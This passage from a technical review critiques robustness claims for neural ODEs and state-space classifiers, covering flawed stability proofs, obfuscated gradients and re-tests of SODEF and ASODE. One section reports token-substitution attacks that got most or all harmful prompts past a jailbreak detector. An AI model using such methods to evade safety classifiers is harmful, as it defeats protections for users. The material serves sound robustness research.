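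The same problem affects the toxicity classifier. Its intervals are not exact in general, and a norm below 1 is not the exact threshold for certification, although Thapliyal describes both as exact. For example, the matrix A with rows (0.6, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.6) rotates each deviation by 45 degrees and shortens it by about 15%, so deviations die out. But A has an infinity-norm of 1.2, so interval widths can grow by 20% at every step. This happens because separate intervals for the two components cannot represent the rotation.

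For a linear classifier with D = 0, one can instead compute the largest possible change in the final score exactly. After T steps, it is δ times the sum of the absolute values of all entries of CB, CAB, …, CA^(T−1)B. This takes little computation and might certify more comments, particularly for the model without the penalty.

RNN-SDP loses less because it solves for all the steps together. Each state difference appears in the inequality for the step that produced it and in the one for the next step, so the steps stay linked. The slopes can still take any values between 0 and 1, including values that no real pair of sequences could produce. Certified training instead changes the network until the bounds are tight enough to use.

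### Certificates on embeddings and changes to text

The limit δ in the toxicity experiment applies to embeddings, but an attacker who edits text cannot move an embedding by an arbitrarily small amount, because replacing a word makes it jump to another point in the embedding space. Thapliyal measured these jumps for the toy classifier. A δ of 0.0001, at which 59.2% of the comments were certified, is well below the average jump from dropping a letter. A δ of 0.001 reaches only the closest synonym pairs. A δ of 0.005 falls within the range of typical synonyms, but the certified share had already dropped to 12.7% at 0.002.

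Larger radii would not remove the mismatch, because the certificate covers small changes to all words at once, while a substitution makes a large change to one word. Thapliyal therefore treats the comparison as a guide to scale, not as a guarantee against edits.

In a second experiment, Thapliyal trained a larger state-space classifier to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a language model's safety rules. The detector was much more robust to changes in its embeddings than to token substitutions. An attack that moved the embeddings by a 2-norm of up to 0.5 lowered the mean score on 20 harmful prompts only from 3.681 to 3.675, and none escaped detection. With up to ten rounds of token substitution, an attacker who could see only the scores got 93% of 30 direct harmful requests past the detector, and one who could use gradients got all of them past it. The interval certificate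 does not cover this detector, because its proof applies only to the linear toy model.

Thapliyal also trained a simpler detector, a logistic regression on the average embedding, which separated harmful from harmless prompts at least as well as the state-space detector. The simpler detector is also easy to certify, although the paper presents certification as something only the state-space detector can offer. Changing every embedding entry by up to δ changes each entry of the average by at most δ, so the score changes by at most δ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The label cannot change if the clean score is further from the threshold than that.

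For the linear toxicity classifier, word substitutions can be certified directly. Replacing the word at position t changes the final score by CAᵀ⁻ᵗB times the change in the embedding (again with D = 0), regardless of the other words. The exact worst case is therefore the sum of the changes from the worst permitted replacement at each position. With ten synonyms for each of 64 words, this takes 640 calculations, although the attacker can choose among 11⁶⁴ texts. The proof would cover every combination of the listed synonyms, but not inserted words or a paraphrase, which can change the words, their order and the length of the text together.

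## Tests by attack

Several networks built to be stable lost most or all of their apparent gain in robustness when researchers tested them with better attacks. An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the bound is misleading if the attack fails for a reason unrelated to stability.

Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction of change in the pixels that raises the network's loss fastest. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every pixel by the full permitted amount ε in one step, up or down according to the gradient's sign. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, moves any pixel that has left the permitted range back into it. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a common limit is ε = 8/255, or about 0.031.

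### Trajectories that cannot cross

Yan, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, compared neural ODEs with convolutional networks that had about the same number of parameters. The two kinds of network differed only in the middle, where one had an ODE and the other a residual block. Yan and colleagues trained each network three times on clean and noisy images, then attacked the images that it classified correctly. The mean accuracies under PGD were:

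| Images | ε | Convolutional network | Neural ODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.2 | 32.9% | 64.7% |
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 5/255 | 14.0% | 27.2% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 5/255 | 11.2% | 12.3% |

The difference on the ImageNet classes is no larger than the variation between training runs. On the house numbers, both networks kept over 90% accuracy under random noise with a standard deviation of 35 brightness levels, but the attack caused most of its errors with changes of at most 5 levels. Resistance to random noise is therefore poor evidence of resistance to an attacker.

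Yan and colleagues explain the neural ODE's advantage with a classical theorem that two solutions of the same differential equation never meet if they start from different states. In one dimension, a perturbed trajectory therefore stays between the trajectories on either side of it. But those neighbours can move apart. Under x' = x, if trajectories start at 0.9, 1 and 1.1, each is about 15 from the next after 5 units of time. In two or more dimensions, trajectories can also pass around each other, so they no longer confine one another.

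Yan and colleagues then proposed TisODE, the time-invariant steady neural ODE. Its dynamics do not depend explicitly on time, and training penalises movement of the state after the output time T. If the perturbed starting state is a point that the clean trajectory reaches at time T', the perturbed run follows the same trajectory, ahead by T'. The final deviation is then the distance between the clean states at T and T + T', which the penalty keeps small. This argument covers only disturbances along the clean trajectory, but an attacker can push the state in any direction. The penalty is also zero for a state at rest at 0 under dx/dt = x, even though any displacement from 0 grows exponentially.

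*Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler counterexample. If the dynamics are zero everywhere, every state stays where it is, so TisODE's conditions hold but no disturbance shrinks. In the paper's tests, which used no noisy training images, TisODE had 0.4% accuracy on MNIST under PGD with ε = 0.3, compared with 0.29% for a plain neural ODE. On CIFAR-10, TisODE had 7.4% and the plain neural ODE 7.8%.

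### Obfuscated gradients

A defence has obfuscated gradients if it gives a gradient-based attack little useful information about how to change the label. Harmful disturbances may still exist, but the attack does not find them. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, found this problem in a network of their own design. (They are a different group from the developers of FI-ODE.)

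Their network, SONet, consists of blocks with two coupled states:

z' = σ(Wx − γz), x' = σ(−Wᵀz − γx),

where σ is the activation function and γ a damping constant. Without σ and with γ = 0, these equations rotate the combined state (x, z) and preserve its length. Huang and colleagues' theorem covers small positive γ and strictly increasing σ. For any tolerance, it promises a positive radius within which a change to the block's input never moves the output by more than the tolerance, however long the block runs. It does not give the size of that radius.

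The proof also has a gap. It shows that the eigenvalues of the Jacobian have negative real parts and concludes that the state's length never increases. With W = 1, σ = tanh and γ = 0, the quantity log cosh x + log cosh z stays constant, and a state that starts at (5, 5), with length 7.07, reaches a length of 9.31. By continuity, the length also increases for small enough positive γ.

Huang and colleagues set γ to zero in their experiments, and with that setting even the theorem's conclusion can fail. For example, states that start at (10, 0) and (10.1, 0) circle the origin at slightly different speeds, and after about 2,300 units of time they are on opposite sides, about 20 apart. This drift is negligible over one unit of time, so it does not explain the attack results.

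The experiments compared SONet, SOBlock and an ordinary 10-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031. SOBlock is a 10-layer residual network with a stabilised ODE block as its first layer. The ordinary network was trained with TRADES, which includes attacked images in training, while SONet and SOBlock were trained only on clean images.

| Attack | SONet | SOBlock | Residual network with TRADES |
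|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.36% | 91.57% | 76.29% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 61.62% | 62.35% | 45.24% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 24.25% | 55.43% | 44.70% |
| CW | 11.20% | 0% | 39.77% |
| SPSA | 15.10% | 11.68% | 65.97% |

The stabilised networks beat adversarial training in both clean accuracy and robust accuracy, as measured by PGD with 20 steps. But SONet's accuracy falls by another 37 points when PGD runs for longer, so 20 steps were far too few. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) also uses gradients, but its loss depends on the gap between class scores instead of the cross-entropy. SPSA needs no gradients. It makes small random changes to the image and estimates a direction from how the scores change.

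SPSA has less information than PGD, so one would expect it to be the weaker attack, and against the TRADES network it is much weaker. Against SOBlock, however, SPSA reduces accuracy to 12%, compared with 62% under PGD. PGD was therefore not finding the worst disturbances for SOBlock.

### How the solver can hide the gradient

Huang and colleagues traced the problem to solvers that adapt their step sizes to the input. They put the SOBlock into a larger residual network and trained it with different solvers. PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 0% with fixed steps, but 20-step PGD left it between 58% and 71% with adaptive steps. Plain neural ODEs showed the same pattern, with 0% for fixed steps and 36% to 43% for adaptive ones, so the stabilised design was not necessary for apparent robustness.

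One Euler step shows how adaptation can affect the gradient. In one dimension, a step of length h(z) takes the state from z to z + h(z)f(z), whose derivative is

1 + h(z)f'(z) + h'(z)f(z).

If the attacker's software treats the step length as a constant, it leaves out the last term. A change in the image may also make the solver reject or add a step, and the derivative does not account for such a jump. Huang and colleagues measured how the solver's steps moved during an attack on a plain neural ODE. With an error tolerance of 0.1, the end of the first step moved from 0.262 to 0.244. With a tolerance of 0.001, it moved only from 0.097 to 0.094, although the solver also added a step after 1,000 iterations of the attack. They conclude that a loose tolerance perturbs the gradient more, so PGD misses more adversarial examples.

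There is strong evidence for obfuscated gradients but weaker evidence for this mechanism. The tighter tolerance reduced the movement of the first step sixfold, yet accuracy under 20-step PGD fell only from 42.69% to 36.19%. The CW attack reduced SOBlock's accuracy to 0% using gradients computed through an adaptive solver, so those gradients were still informative. The cross-entropy loss may have been part of the problem, because its gradient almost vanishes when a network is very confident.

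Huang and colleagues trained a separate network for each solver, so the networks they compared differ in weights as well as solver. A cleaner test would keep the weights fixed, compute disturbances through a fixed-step solver, and check whether they also change the label under the adaptive solver.

Adaptive steps cannot explain the earlier results of Yan and colleagues, who used Euler's method with a fixed step of 0.1. Their networks, images and disturbance limits also differed from those of Huang and colleagues, whose fixed-step solvers took one step of length 1. But Yan and colleagues compared the two kinds of network using only random noise, FGSM and PGD, so they did not rule out some other form of obfuscation.

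### SODEF and the missing radius

SODEF, the network of Kang and colleagues, is designed to make the clean features stable equilibria of the ODE. A feature extractor turns the image into the initial state z(0), and training penalises movement there so that z(0) lies near an equilibrium. Training also encourages a Jacobian whose diagonal entries are negative and each larger in absolute value than the other entries in its row combined. All eigenvalues of such a matrix have negative real parts. The readout's weight vectors are fixed and point as far away from each other as possible, to keep the classes apart.

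The theoretical argument is that if z(0) is a stable equilibrium, there exists some δ > 0 such that every solution that starts within δ of z(0) converges to it. (Here δ is a distance between states, not a disturbance of the image.) This statement gives no certified radius, because it holds however small δ is. Consider

x' = −x + x³/r².

For any r > 0, the derivative at x = 0 is −1, so the origin is stable and attracts nearby solutions at the same initial rate. But solutions that start beyond r move away from it. With r = 0.001, the origin is still stable, but a displacement of 0.002 is enough to escape. A certificate would need a bound on the Jacobian throughout a region around z(0) and a limit on how much the extractor amplifies a change in the image.

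The condition on the rows is the same as a negative matrix measure in the infinity-norm. If it held at every state, with a fixed margin, the ODE would be contracting and the deviation would have an explicit bound. Kang and colleagues impose it only at the initial states and only on average. Their training penalty also adds up the rows, so a diagonal Jacobian with entries −5 and 1 receives a lower penalty than one with entries −2 and −2, although the first stretches deviations in one direction.

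Kang and colleagues also prove that if the clean features fill an open region, they cannot all be stable equilibria, because the dynamics, and therefore the Jacobian, would be zero throughout that region. Training can at best place stable equilibria near the features, so some clean states have to move.

The reported accuracies were nonetheless high. On CIFAR-10, SODEF had 55.59% accuracy under PGD, compared with 3.09% for the same kind of network without an ODE, and clean accuracy fell only from 95.2% to 95.0%. On CIFAR-100, Kang and colleagues used AutoAttack, which combines three gradient-based attacks with Square, a search that uses only the network's outputs. With disturbances of up to 0.5 in the 2-norm, SODEF had 79.10% accuracy, compared with 0% for the network without an ODE.

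The CIFAR-100 result depended strongly on how long the ODE ran:

| Running time T | One gradient attack (APGD) | Square | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.20% | 84.67% | 2.00% |
| 6 | 23.67% | 87.20% | 4.33% |
| 7 | 69.67% | 86.90% | 30.66% |
| 8 | 85.33% | 86.33% | 78.80% |
| 10 | 86.88% | 86.75% | 79.10% |

Kang and colleagues expected longer runs to help because disturbances have more time to fade. However, the gradient of the final state with respect to the image also fades, so a gradient attack could fail even if the label remained easy to change. The results fit this explanation, since accuracy under the gradient attack jumps between T = 6 and T = 8 while accuracy under Square hardly changes. But Square is too weak an attack to settle the question, because even at T = 1 accuracy was 84.67% under Square and only 2% under the combined attacks.

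A transfer attack computes the disturbances on another network, so it doesn't use the defended network's gradients. When Kang and colleagues used an ordinary residual network for this on CIFAR-10, SODEF's accuracy was 34%, down from 55.59% under the direct PGD attack. An attacker with full access to SODEF could use the same disturbed images, so the accuracy under direct attack substantially overstated SODEF's robustness. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that obfuscated gradients may be the cause, citing Huang and colleagues, and add that 34% is still far above the accuracy of the other neural ODEs under direct attack.

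### The re-test of SODEF

Kang and colleagues also attached SODEF to a network already trained with TRADES. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 53.69% to 57.76% at ε = 8/255, and from 59.42% to 67.75% for disturbances of up to 0.5 in the 2-norm.

The separate results for each attack at ε = 8/255 are another warning sign. Square reduced the combined network's accuracy to 62.21%, while the three gradient attacks left it between 64% and 83%. Against the original network, all three gradient attacks were stronger than Square.

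*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested this combination. Kang and colleagues had already tried to transfer AutoAttack's disturbances from the TRADES network, but AutoAttack returns the original image if the network already misclassifies it or if no attack succeeds. The TRADES network has a clean accuracy of 85.48% and a robust accuracy of 53.69%, so this applies to about 68% of the test images. Because most of the transferred images were therefore clean, SODEF could hardly score below the TRADES network's own robust accuracy, however fragile it was. AutoAttack also stops once it has changed the label, so its disturbances may be only just strong enough to fool the TRADES network.

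Croce and colleagues instead ran APGD, an improved version of PGD, for 100 steps on every image. They used three different losses and kept increasing them even after the TRADES network had made an error. An attack counted as successful if any of the resulting images fooled SODEF. On 1,000 test images, the accuracies were:

| Limit on the disturbance | TRADES alone, AutoAttack | With SODEF, transferred AutoAttack | With SODEF, transferred APGD |
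|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 per pixel | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
| 0.5 in the 2-norm | 59.1% | 66.8% | 58.2% |

The gain from SODEF disappeared in both norms. With only 1,000 images, a difference of one or two points does not firmly establish that SODEF weakened the network. But the transferred attack never used SODEF's gradients, so an attack designed for the combined network might reduce accuracy further. SODEF also doubled the time to classify an image. Croce and colleagues tested only the combination with TRADES on CIFAR-10, so the high CIFAR-100 accuracy remains unconfirmed.

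The same study examined a defence by Chen and colleagues that uses control theory to correct an image's path through a network's layers. Its reported accuracy of 34.5% at ε = 2/255 fell to 5.6%, and the correction made each classification take 59 times as long.

### The asymptotically stable network of 2022

*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks via Neural Dynamic System* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2022) proposed ASODE, which applies the ODE directly to the image and then classifies the result. The ODE is supposed to return a disturbed image to the clean one. This removes one gap in SODEF's argument, because no feature extractor can amplify the disturbance before the ODE acts on it.

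The main theorem assumes that every clean image is an asymptotically stable equilibrium, meaning that it stays where it is and attracts all sufficiently close states. It concludes that, for some δ > 0, every disturbance smaller than δ fades. Like the corresponding statement for SODEF, it gives no value for the radius δ.

Its assumption also conflicts with how Li and colleagues define the clean images, because they assume that each clean image has a small ball around it that consists entirely of clean images. If every image in the ball is an equilibrium, none of them moves, so no other image in the ball can converge to the one at the centre. The conflict remains even though the dynamics of ASODE can depend on time, because an equilibrium must stay at rest at all times. The impossibility result for SODEF's features uses the same observation.

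The training loss has a problem too. As printed, some of its terms use the absolute values of the Jacobian's diagonal entries, so they treat a deviation that grows at rate 5 the same as one that shrinks at rate 5. Another term trains the ODE to return randomly disturbed images to the clean ones, which encourages convergence on the training samples. Minimizing these terms does not guarantee a bound for the trained network.

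Li and colleagues tested ASODE with FGSM and PGD:

| Images and attack | SODEF | ASODE |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 63.36% | 65.13% |
| MNIST, PGD | 45.25% | 46.85% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 68.05% | 69.94% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 55.59% | 57.35% |

The gains of 1.6 to 1.9 points are smaller than the variation of up to 3% that Kang and colleagues reported between repeated runs. The comparison on CIFAR-10 is also doubtful. Li and colleagues report that they re-implemented the earlier methods and attacked with ε = 0.031, but their SODEF accuracies match to two decimal places those in the 2021 paper, which gives ε = 0.1.

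Different pixel scales do not explain the discrepancy. Kang and colleagues divided pixel values by a standard deviation of about 0.2, and AutoAttack is the only attack they say they ran on the original images. If their ε applied to the rescaled pixels, it corresponds to about 0.02 on the original scale, which still differs from 0.031.

Li and colleagues did not report a transfer attack, AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack, so ASODE's results leave open whether the ODE removes disturbances or only makes them harder for PGD to find. Huang and colleagues had raised this problem two years earlier.

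### Clean accuracy and the price of robustness

TRADES has a parameter that controls how strongly training favours robustness over clean accuracy. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, raising it from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 82.74% to 76.29% and raised accuracy under 1,000-step PGD from 35.78% to 44.70%. Accuracy under the CW attack rose less, from 35.78% to 39.77%.

SODEF appears to gain robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 while losing at most 0.3 points of clean accuracy. This is possible in principle, because a classifier can be both accurate and robust when classes are well separated. But obfuscated gradients are a plausible explanation for a large gain with so little loss, and when SODEF was combined with TRADES, the gain did not hold under the transfer attack.

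### From encouraging stability to proving it

A training penalty can encourage contraction without guaranteeing it. The contractivity-promoting regularisation of Zakwan and colleagues (2025) does not establish contraction unless someone also checks the contraction condition on the trained weights at every relevant state. The weight changes of De Marinis and colleagues (2025) come closer to a proof, but their target growth exponent still needs a rigorous check.

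An attack can succeed without contradicting a rigorous bound on the ODE if the feature extractor amplifies the disturbance, or if the attack and the proof use different norms. For example, changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a disturbance with a 2-norm of about 1.74, so a proof for disturbances with a 2-norm of up to 0.5 would not cover it.

LyaNet also illustrates the difference between training for stability and proving it. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues train the dynamics to converge to the correct class without explicitly optimising for robustness, and report that this can improve accuracy under attack over ordinary neural ODE training. In the FI-ODE experiments, the network trained with LyaNet's loss did best under attack but had no certified images.
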